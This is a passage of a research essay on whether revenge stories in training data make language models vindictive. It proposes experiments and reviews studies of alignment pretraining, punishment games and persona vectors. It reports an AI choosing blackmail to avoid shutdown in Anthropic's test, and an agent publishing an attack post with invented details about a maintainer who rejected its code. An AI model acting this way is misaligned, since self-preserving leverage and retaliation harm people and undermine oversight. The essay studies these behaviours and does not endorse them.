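Researchers could find out which lesson models learn by varying the endings of otherwise identical stories. They might start with a few thousand stories in which somebody wrongs a likeable character, and write three versions of each:

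- revenge rewarded: Ana burns down the bakery, and the narrator makes her happier for it;
- revenge regretted: Ana burns down the bakery, and she is miserable and wishes she hadn't;
- settlement: Victor returns her share, and they agree on terms.

The fire should be described in the same words in both revenge versions. *Story Imprinting* used a method that would help, generating the dialogue first and adding the narration separately so that one could be changed without changing the other. A fourth set of stories, in which nobody wrongs anybody, would serve as a baseline.

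The researchers would then train matched models with the same starting point, the same other training text in the same order and the same post-training. Roland and So did something similar when they trained BERT with and without novels. Each version would need several training runs, since models trained on the same data can differ by chance. The stories should make up only a small part of the training text, as they would in a real corpus. The researchers could also present some of the stories as news reports, to test whether models learn more from revenge presented as real.

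| Result | What the models probably learned |
|---|---|
| Models trained on rewarded revenge retaliate most | To share the narrator's approval |
| Both groups trained on revenge retaliate equally, and more than the settlement group | To copy the act, whatever its moral |
| All groups retaliate equally | Nothing measurable from this number of stories |

If the models trained on regretted revenge retaliated less than the baseline, tragedies about revenge might even be useful training material.

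### Why the punishment must be costly and unable to deter

The experiment needs a test in which only a vindictive model would punish, since a fine meant to hurt a cheat usually looks like one meant to deter him. Training may not distinguish the two motives either. Macé and colleagues suggest that a system could acquire a desire to punish because that is simpler to learn than how to work out when punishment is useful.

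Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated people's desire for vengeance from their desire to deter. In their game, players entrusted money to a trustee, who received several times the amount and could return up to half of it or nothing. One of the players then received five Swiss francs, which he could keep or spend on reducing the trustee's earnings, paying 10 centimes for every 20 removed. In the open condition, the trustee would learn about the punishment. In the hidden condition, he would not, and he couldn't work it out from his earnings because he didn't know how much he had originally received. In a third condition, a computer decided how much the trustee returned.

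Each motive predicts a different answer to the question of whether people will punish unfair returns more than fair ones:

| Motive | Open | Hidden | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| General spite, or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A punishment that only the punisher knows about can't deter anyone, so someone who cares only about deterrence should spend no money on it. But the 111 men who played the punisher spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had been unfair (d = 0.74 where they were the victims), and more when he had chosen to be unfair than when the computer had made the choice. They spent more still when he would find out about the punishment, so deterrence seems to have mattered too.

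A model could play the same game for points that it needs for some other task. Its score would be

vindictive spending = hidden spending when the partner chose to keep everything − hidden spending when a computer chose for him

If models trained on rewarded revenge scored 5 points on average and models trained on settlements scored 1, the stories' effect would be 4 points. The researchers should also test wrongs done to someone else, because an assistant will deal more often with people who have cheated its user than with people who have cheated the assistant itself. Punishers in Crockett's study also retaliated in secret for a bystander, though less than for themselves.

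Existing tests of language models often lack these conditions. In a game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the model gives its partner 50 points, gets nothing back, and can then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. But the instructions leave it uncertain whether the two will interact again, so a model that punishes might be protecting itself. Counting punishments can also mislead. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models tended to punish players who contributed more to a shared fund, and did so before anyone had punished them. The punishment a model received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12), so the models apparently weren't retaliating.

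Tests that use hidden punishment could miss one kind of vindictiveness, because many avengers, including the Count, want their victims to know why they are suffering. In *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) studied 805 people whose partners had left them to do most of a shared job. At no cost to themselves, they could cut the partner's one-dollar bonus by 50 cents or 90 cents, or leave it alone. When no option came with an explanation, 20% chose the 50-cent cut. This rose to 41% when that cut came with a message saying that it was for being unfair, and most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have imposed the harsher cut. A message that only announced the loss raised the figure to 26%, which was not a significant increase, so the researchers found little evidence that people wanted suffering for its own sake.

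The proposed test should therefore include a final round in which the partner learns why he was punished and never plays again. The model could send him an explanation for free, or pay to add a fine. If it sends only the explanation, its goal is for him to understand, but if it keeps paying for fines, its goal seems to be to harm him. If the partner is human, the fine might still deter him from cheating someone else later. Researchers could instead use a program as the partner and delete it after the game, but then the model might reasonably doubt that it was hurting anyone. It would be best to run both versions.

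The model should also be able to ask for its points back. *Why we don't always punish* notes that people do not always choose punishment when they have another way to restore justice, so a model that can only punish or do nothing may look more vindictive than it is.

*Does suffering suffice?* suggests that people may punish even in secret out of a habit of protecting their reputations, and a model could copy that habit without wanting anyone to suffer. This would make a single model's score hard to interpret. Comparing matched models reduces the problem, because they would all have learned the habit from the same ordinary text and would differ only in the stories they were trained on.

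Asking the models why they punished would be a poor substitute for the test. The punishers in Crockett's study rated deterrence as a stronger motive than retribution, at 3.06 against 1.75 on a five-point scale, but their ratings for retribution did not correlate with how much they spent on it (r = .017). A model trained on people's explanations of their own revenge may have learned to give the same respectable reasons.

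## Do stories in training text change how models behave?

Training on documents about AI systems can change how a language model behaves. In experiments, examples of good behavior have improved models' behavior more reliably than examples of bad behavior have worsened it. But these documents are about AIs that deceive people or resist being shut down, or that could do so and choose not to. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with stories about human revenge.

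### Models that read about good and bad AIs

Researchers call an AI "aligned" if it behaves as people intend and "misaligned" if it does something else, such as lying to its developers to avoid being replaced. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether reading about misaligned AIs makes a model misaligned. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what they read about AI:

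- baseline: ordinary web text, including whatever it says about AI;
- filtered: the same text without most discussion of AI or of sinister machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*;
- bad examples: ordinary web text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which an AI does something misaligned;
- good examples: ordinary web text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which an AI behaves well in the same situations.

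Other language models wrote the artificial documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Only some of the documents were fiction, and the main results don't show how much of the effect came from the fiction.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or pretend to do so while secretly making the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents.

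| Training text | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, and the model can't just have memorised responses to particular situations, because it did equally well on the held-out questions. But those questions had the same format as the others and dealt with similar dangers. The good examples made little difference to traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness on a general personality test.

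The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Training on them raised the rate of bad choices by six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. Each question had two answers, and the researchers presented them in both orders, so a model that guessed or always picked the first answer would choose the bad action 50% of the time. The model trained on bad examples chose it 51% of the time, so it had lost the baseline's slight preference for good actions but had not gained an overall preference for bad ones.

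The baseline had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, which pulls a score towards 50%. Part of the gap between its 45% and the filtered model's 31% may therefore reflect how the models handled multiple-choice questions, not what they had learned about AI.

### Bad examples early and late in training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, which included safety examples, and repeated the test with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the matched questions, the baseline now made bad choices 34% of the time, the filtered model 28% and the model with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples made bad choices 21% of the time, which was also less often than the baseline.

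The researchers suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour early on may be easier to train out of it. Post-training can discourage deception more precisely if the model already has a clear representation of what deception is. But the outcome changed when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining. On the held-out questions, the results were:

| When the model read the added bad examples | Before post-training | After post-training |
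|---|---|---|
| Not at all (baseline) | 40% | 31% |
| Throughout | 40% | 15% |
| Only in roughly the last tenth | 60% | 38% |
| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 68% | 38% |

Unlike the 51%, scores of 60% and 68% show a real preference for the bad action, and some of the harm survived post-training. The models trained on bad examples late in the process saw about 500 million tokens of them. The model trained on them throughout saw eleven times as many, including a similar number in the last stage, yet it behaved better. Tice and colleagues can't fully explain this. They also trained only one model for each recipe, because each cost about $35,000, so their reported margins of error come from rewording the questions rather than repeating the training.

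If the pattern is real, fiction's effect on a model may depend on when in training it appears. Novels in a pretraining corpus are usually mixed with other text from the start, which is more like the case where bad examples did no lasting harm. Further training a finished base model on thrillers would be closer to the cases where the bad examples came late. The comparison is loose, since thrillers have human characters and the artificial documents described AIs in the situations on the test.

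### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Filtering lowered the rate of bad choices on the matched questions by 14 points, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. Good examples left little room for filtering to lower the rate further. The rate was 4% with both changes and 9% with good examples alone, and after post-training the gap was two points.

The filter was also crude. It used a list of forbidden terms and flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main corpus. It is unlikely that so many documents were about how AIs behave, so the filter probably removed a lot of writing about computers, technology and science fiction that had nothing to do with misalignment.

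Tice and colleagues think that the filtered model lacked information about the dangers in the test because its training text contained almost nothing about AIs making important decisions. In many of the good documents, an AI considers the bad action and then rejects it. A comparable story about humans is Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, in which Prospero has the men who overthrew him at his mercy and decides to forgive them. A developer who deleted every text about revenge would probably lose *The Tempest* along with *The Count of Monte Cristo*, and the model would have fewer examples of people deciding against revenge.

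However, models trained on either of two story collections did much worse on the test than a model trained on the documents written for it. In this side experiment, Tice and colleagues made the first collection by inserting kind and dependable AI characters into out-of-copyright novels, such as an AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. It had 5,219 texts and about 880 million tokens. The second had 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being with an invented name.

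The researchers offer several explanations. The successful documents resembled the test, while most of the text in the novels was about other characters, scenery and plot. A small model may also be unable to generalize from an AI behaving politely on a raft to a decision about deceiving its developers. These explanations would also apply to revenge fiction, since hardly any of it is about AI assistants.

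### Stories about well-behaved AIs and the blackmail test

Anthropic got better results from stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why some Claude models committed blackmail in a test. In one version, an AI reading a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The AI can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

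In the reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model uses the affair as leverage to stop the shutdown so that it can keep pursuing its assigned goal. Kyle's suffering does not itself serve that goal, so the blackmail is not vindictive retaliation. The test is relevant because the researchers' explanation of the blackmail involves fiction.

The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded misaligned behaviour such as blackmail. If it had, the rate of misaligned behaviour should have risen when they ran a smaller version of post-training. Instead, the rate fell slightly and then levelled off. They concluded that the behaviour came mainly from pretraining and that post-training had failed to remove it. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no email account or other tools to misuse.

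They hypothesize that the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story, then follows patterns learned in pretraining for how an AI behaves in such a story and stops acting as the Assistant that post-training produced. In support of this, they changed the AI's name in a related test that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much worse under randomly chosen names than as Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

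The effect of the name fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Post-training may have tied good behaviour to the name "Claude", in which case another name would weaken it even if the model didn't process the situation as a story. Keeping the name fixed and varying how dramatic the situation is would help. The scenario could mention the AI's replacement in a dull notice about software licences, with no affair and no deadline. If the hypothesis is right, the model should behave better when the situation looks less like a plot.

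Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's predictions about how AI characters behave. They used a language model to write stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, roughly a hundred novels' worth, and then on ordinary chats. The stories weren't about blackmail or anything else in the tests, but the model misbehaved much less often than one trained without the stories.

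A larger collection, which combined stories with documents explaining the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories alone can't be credited with that drop. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents already in use reduced the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation and described its thoughts and feelings.

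This narration may explain some of the difference from Tice and colleagues' result, since their AI characters were often companions in somebody else's adventure. Anthropic used far less text but focused on the AI's decisions. The models and tests also differed, so the comparison can't show which kind of story works best.

The narration also fits another of Kutasov and colleagues' findings, that explaining a good decision can teach a model more than showing it. Training Claude on examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. If the same is true of bad behaviour, a novel that spends three chapters justifying an avenger could affect a model more than one that only describes the killing, though nobody has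 tested this.

### Whether science fiction was to blame

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction, where many AIs behave badly. They didn't test this by retraining the model without science fiction in its pretraining corpus. Good stories reduced the blackmail in their experiments, but that doesn't show where the model's expectations came from. It could equally have picked them up from news articles, online arguments about AI risk or stories about human blackmailers.

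Some readers mistook the hypothesis for a finding. In October 2026, the news site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail. The corrected version also notes that later Claude models, which almost never commit blackmail in this test, may have been pretrained on descriptions of it.

Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on the good stories with a model trained on no stories, so their comparison doesn't show whether the good behaviour in the stories mattered. They could test this by training a third model on equally well-written stories in which AIs do nothing admirable. The researchers are unsure what the stories need to contain.

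*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) shows why a comparison with neutral text is useful. Researchers trained models on calm or neutral narration, then tested how they behaved after repeated rejection. Given the same conversations as the original model, the model trained on calm narration misbehaved 18.5 percentage points less often, and the one trained on neutral narration 16.3 points less often. Without the neutral version, readers could easily have credited the improvement to calmness. Most of the improvement was also general and had little to do with how the models responded to rejection.

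Good results on one test may also fail to carry over to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped committing blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than later models did. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Revenge stories might likewise do less damage if a model applies what it learns from them only in similar settings, such as duels and poisonings. But this narrowness would also make it harder for developers to train vindictiveness out of a model.

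### Character traits that form early in pretraining

If pretraining supplies the characters a model falls back on, researchers should be able to see them forming. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits, including "evil", in 17 copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saved at different points in its pretraining.

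Their method measures a trait as a direction in the model's internal activity. They had the model continue descriptions of a man called Alex, who was malicious in some and harmless in others. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set of continuations and subtracted one average from the other:

evil vector = average activity for malicious Alex − average activity for harmless Alex

Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activity while it writes makes the text more malicious. The researchers could extract a working vector after only 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. If fiction makes up 1.4% of Olmo 3's corpus, as estimated earlier, the model had by then been trained on more than a thousand novels' worth of fiction and far more text of other kinds.

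The early vectors also worked on the finished assistant, so post-training had not erased this representation of evil. Post-training did weaken their effect, mostly at the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In a second model, Apertus, the "evil" vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect after post-training, so this result may depend on the model.

In another test, the researchers extracted the vector from narrated scenes about Alex and used it to steer dialogue. This raised the malice of the dialogue by 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 18.8 for a vector extracted from dialogue. The model therefore seems to use much of the same representation for evil in narratives and in conversations, which makes it more plausible that something learned from a novel could show up in a chat. But the researchers added the vector themselves, and the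 experiment doesn't show that anything in an ordinary conversation would have the same effect.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also sorted the malicious continuations into psychologist Roy Baumeister's four kinds of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm from wounded pride, harm in the service of a moral ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining, while harm from wounded pride or idealism remained rare. Vindictive retaliation could involve all three of these motives, since an avenger may feel humiliated, believe he is right, and enjoy seeing his enemy suffer.

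The prompts covered situations such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, where he has nothing to avenge, so we can't infer from the results that models learn little about revenge. The researchers also didn't alter the corpus, so they can't say whether the model learned about evil from novels, news reports or forum quarrels. Repeating the procedure with prompts in which Alex's partner has cheated him would at least show when a model begins to represent vengefulness, and whether post-training suppresses it.

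### Dark stories in the prompt

A story in a conversation can also affect a model, without any training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave ten models grim narratives, followed by a standard set of questions about right and wrong. Of the 300 narratives, 100 described killings adapted from real criminal cases, and the rest described everyday wrongs such as deception, violence and invasion of privacy.

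Most models then gave fewer correct answers, with average drops of 12% to 31%. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 60% correct to 49% after reading about the killings, and the small model Mistral-7B fell from 53% to 39%. A few models, including one from Nvidia, hardly changed. Stories in the first person ("I committed...") had a stronger effect than the same events told in the third person. All ten models were fairly old by the time the study appeared, so newer ones may respond differently.

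Some models in this test began to excuse minor misconduct, but others became overcautious and condemned harmless behaviour, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model has become more tolerant of wrongdoing. The main comparison was with no narrative, so some of the errors could come from having to answer after a long stretch of irrelevant text. Testing a cheerful story of the same length would help to separate the effect of the story's content from the effect of its length.

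The models' responses to stories about bullying and betrayal are the most relevant to revenge. Yu and colleagues found that these responses showed more hopelessness and less empathy, although a model might have been expected to side with the victim and call for the bully's punishment. In their example, a student whose classmates mock him asks an AI counsellor for help, and it tells him that it may be safer to stop expecting any. The advice is bad but not vindictive. However, the stories had no avengers, so nothing in them would prompt a model that continued their mood to suggest revenge.

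These are effects of context. The model's parameters stay the same, and a new conversation begins without the story. Discussing a revenge novel with an assistant might therefore affect its advice for the rest of that conversation. This tells us little about a model trained on the novel among billions of other documents, because that model keeps only what it learned from the novel and doesn't have the text in its context when a user talks to it.

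### Experiments that come closer to revenge

*Story Imprinting* has the closest thing to a training experiment on retaliation, in which helpful advisers gave harmful advice to people who had insulted them. But it didn't compare endings that reward revenge with endings in which the character regrets it.

*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) compared models trained further on three kinds of fiction. A program estimated how often their continuations contained behaviour that breaks social norms. The rate was 81% for a model trained on *Plotto*, a collection of plot outlines, 64% for one trained on short everyday stories, and 35% for one trained on science fiction. A second round of training, which rewarded acceptable behaviour, lowered the rates to 59%, 26% and 15%.

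So the kind of fiction a model is trained on can affect how the characters in its own stories behave, though not necessarily how it behaves as an assistant. The three collections also differed in length, style and subject. The 64% rate for everyday stories suggests that the program's definition of norm-breaking was broad. The study is useful mainly as a warning against guessing behavior from genre, since science fiction had the lowest rate of norm-breaking of the three.

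In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models on items from personality questionnaires to give them narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic traits. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on other tasks to resemble that of people with those traits. In the 318 people studied for comparison, a tendency to feel good when others suffer linked the traits, and this tendency is close to the motive in vindictive retaliation. But a questionnaire item states an attitude outright, whereas a reader of Dumas has to work out the Count's attitude from what he does and says over hundreds of pages.

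*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closer to how a novel conveys a character. The researchers told a model that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, and trained it on reactions that implied a belief, such as being worthless or incapable. The belief persisted in other roles. In four of the five sets of results, models with the "worthless" belief were about 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy. Models with the "incapable" belief said "I don't know" more often.

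Models trained to believe they were unlovable expected slightly worse treatment from other people. None of the trained beliefs made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, which they refused at least 94% of the time. A grim view of itself or other people therefore doesn't automatically make a model dangerous. A more relevant experiment would train a model on the reactions of someone who has been cheated and wants the cheat to suffer, then test how the model responds when a user cheats it.

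Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could, without training anything, run a small test of whether reading about well-behaved AIs changes the advice a model gives about revenge. They would need to score the questions about payback separately in the personality test that Tice and colleagues used. One of its roughly 8,000 questions is whether it is acceptable to destroy a woman's business as "payback" for damage she has done. Two of the answers recommend talking to her or improving one's own business, and the other two recommend hacking her systems or spreading rumours. Tice and colleagues reported only overall scores for traits such as psychopathy. They found that good examples lowered the psychopathy score before post-training, and that most of the differences disappeared afterwards.

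It wouldn't show how training on stories about vengeful people affects a model. To test that, researchers would have to vary the revenge stories themselves, as in the experiment proposed earlier. At $35,000 a model, pretraining four models from scratch, one for each of three versions of the stories and one as a baseline, would cost about $140,000, and several times that with repeated runs. Adding the stories only in a short final stage would be far cheaper, but it would probably exaggerate their effect, since models normally train on novels from the start of pretraining.

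## Do current models retaliate?

Language models sometimes return insults, and in games they sometimes punish players who cheat. In one well-documented case, an AI agent publicly attacked a man who had turned down its work. Models vary greatly in how readily they retaliate, and some go on cooperating with a player who has just cheated them. The evidence doesn't show that any model harmed someone because it wanted that person to suffer. Most of the tests used models that their makers have since replaced.

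### Rude replies in a parking dispute

Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper tested whether ChatGPT answers rudeness with rudeness. According to Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, they used video recordings of five real arguments over parking spaces. They told ChatGPT 4.0 who was involved in each argument and where it seemed to be happening, then had it reply turn by turn, with access to everything said so far. They compared its replies with those of the people in the recordings.

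ChatGPT often began with sarcasm, which let it be rude without openly breaking its rules on politeness. As the arguments went on, it produced insults, and eventually swearing and threats. At several points it was ruder than the person whose part it was playing. Tantucci and Culpeper concluded that the growing hostility had overridden the model's training to be polite.

The university's announcement says that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", which is more than the experiment showed. ChatGPT was continuing a quarrel between two other people, and a good prediction of what an angry driver says next is often an insult. Nobody had wronged ChatGPT, and its threats couldn't hurt anyone. The other person's lines came from a recording, so a calm reply from ChatGPT could not have calmed that person down.

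Five arguments with one model are too few to estimate how often this happens. It would help to run the same arguments with ChatGPT as itself, for example as a customer service assistant whose user is shouting about a parking fine. If it still made threats, its makers would have more reason to worry. The assistant in *Story Imprinting* became hostile to rude users, but the researchers had deliberately trained it on stories of that kind.

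### How models answer a defection

Games show more clearly what a model does to someone who cheats it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets 0. If the same two players play several rounds, each can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round.

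Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments of this game and collected almost 32,000 decisions. Most of the opponents were simple programs, such as one that copies the other player's last move. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew what it was. Three of the tournaments used the same two models and differed only in that chance:

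| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini was quicker to retaliate and quicker to exploit partners who cooperated. OpenAI's model kept cooperating in the shortest matches, although more and more of its opponents were defecting. Successful players gained copies in the tournament at the expense of unsuccessful ones, and OpenAI's model soon had no copies left. Claude 3 Haiku, which entered only the last tournament, was the most forgiving of the three and often cooperated again with a player that had just cheated it.

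Gemini's 2.2% can't be mostly retaliation, because matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round lasted only 1.3 rounds on average. Even a defection right after an opponent's defection is weak evidence of a grudge, because defecting always earns more in that round (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0) and the models' instructions were to score as many points as they could.

A much larger study with newer models has the same difficulty. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one example, after a partner cooperates for four rounds and then defects twice, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperates, while GPT-5 Nano defects and gives the repeated defections as a reason.

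GPT-5 Nano's explanation sounds like retaliation, but the model cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the opening one, when nobody had done anything to it. Affonso defines forgiveness as the chance that a model cooperates after its opponent has defected. A model that hardly ever cooperates will score close to zero on this measure without holding anything against anyone. A better measure of retaliation would be the difference that the opponent's behaviour makes:

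retaliation = chance of cooperating after cooperation − chance of cooperating after defection

A model that cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 30% after its partner defects scores 60 percentage points. A model that cooperates 2% of the time in both cases scores zero. Even a high score would not show why the model defects, since it might do so to protect itself or to teach its partner a lesson.

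The last round removes one of these motives, because defecting then can't influence the partner's later moves. People still cooperate in about 10 to 20% of final rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 56.9%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A selfish player should defect in the last round even against a partner who has always cooperated, so Gemini's defection doesn't look like revenge either.

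### Paying to punish

Punishment is more informative when the punisher has to give something up to inflict it. In the game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* described earlier, a model can give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who gave it nothing in return for 50 points. In another version, one player takes points from a second player, and the model, which has lost nothing, can give up 6 points to punish the first player. The researchers ran each game 100 times per model. The second model in each pair below is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

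| Model | Punished when it was the victim | Punished when someone else was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 100% |

GPT-4o almost always punished on behalf of a stranger and rarely did so for itself, which is the opposite of what a personal grudge would produce. The people in Crockett's study punished more when they were the victims. But the offenses in GPT-4o's two games also differ. The model's own partner only fails to give, while the other player takes points from a stranger, which most people would consider worse. A fairer comparison would have someone take points from the model.

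In all three pairs, the reasoning model punished less often when it was the victim. A reasoning model may be more likely to realize that spending 6 points gains it nothing. If a habit of retaliating does come from human text, this reasoning could restrain it. However, DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than the other model in its pair when the victim was a stranger.

Some models seem to punish unfairness with little regard for what it costs them. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), models could pay to punish a player who had split money unfairly with another player. People punished less as the split became fairer or the punishment more expensive. GPT models punished very unfair splits more often than people did, DeepSeek-V3 punished all unfair splits at a high rate whatever the cost, and Qwen-2.5 rarely punished at all.

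*Outraged AI* (2025) ran a similar game for 60 rounds and asked the models to report their emotions before and after they decided. It concluded that emotion mattered more than cost in the models' decisions. A model that ignores the cost of punishing behaves somewhat like an avenger, who may ruin himself to get even. But the model's reported outrage may only repeat what people usually write about unfairness.

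Secret punishment would be a better test, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* partly provides one. Its Qwen 2.5 models played in groups of four, and each could anonymously spend a token to remove three from another player. Human free riders in such games sometimes retaliate against the people they suspect of punishing them. The near-zero correlations reported earlier show that the models didn't. The word "punishment" didn't provoke retaliation either, since calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" instead had no consistent effect on how much the models contributed to the group.

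Anonymity also makes revenge harder, since a model would have to guess which player to retaliate against. Anonymous punishment can still deter, because players who lose tokens may behave better in later rounds. Neither this game nor the 50-point game includes the controls for deterrence and general spite described earlier.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent appeared to retaliate against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent, using an account called MJ Rathbun, had offered the project a small change that would make the code run faster. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up AI agents on their own computers and leave them to work.

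Shambaugh closed the request. The project required a human to take part in any contribution and to understand it. Shambaugh also explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written up the task as practice for new programmers. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, dated 11 February and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story".

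Shambaugh's first account, which the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces, quotes the post at length. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice and said he had "lashed out" because he felt threatened by an AI that could do his job. Some details in the post were invented. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including that research can serve as a weapon and that one should fight back. The agent then apologised, both in the original discussion and in another post, and went on offering code to other projects.

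About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too unreliable to be worth having, so they would have rejected the change no matter who had written it.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh published the operator's account, which describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, manage its own reminders and blog often about its work. Otherwise they mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They said that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. They left it running for six days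 after the post.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, to push back, not to let humans or AIs "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the instruction "Don't stand down" had appeared in it.

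Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch, which is some evidence for the first possibility. But constant activity shows only that software was running the account, and the operator could have sent it a message at any time. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on 12 February that an OpenClaw bot might well do this unprompted, but that it would also be trivial to tell one to.

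Even if the agent acted alone, the attack may not have been vindictive. The agent was trying to get its code accepted, and public shame can pressure a maintainer, much as the AI in Anthropic's blackmail test threatened to expose an affair to avoid being shut down. The second post, which advised fighting back, is closer to revenge, but it too might have been an attempt to change how projects treat AI contributors. A clearer example of revenge would be an agent that kept attacking Shambaugh after it had concluded that its code would never be accepted. This agent apologised and is not known to have attacked anyone else.

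We can't tell from this case whether fiction played any part in the attack. The operator switched between models from several companies, so we don't know which one wrote the post, let alone which novels it had learned from. The instructions alone might explain the behaviour. So might the many real blog posts in which programmers accuse maintainers of gatekeeping, which the attack resembles more than it does a revenge novel like *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The agent had also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up the post's tone there.

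We also don't know how many other agents had code rejected that month and moved on to the next project. To find out what caused the attack, researchers could reject contributions from many copies of the same agent, some with the combative file and some with a bland one. To test the effect of fiction, they would need to repeat this with models whose training data differed only in the stories it included.

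### Anger inside the model

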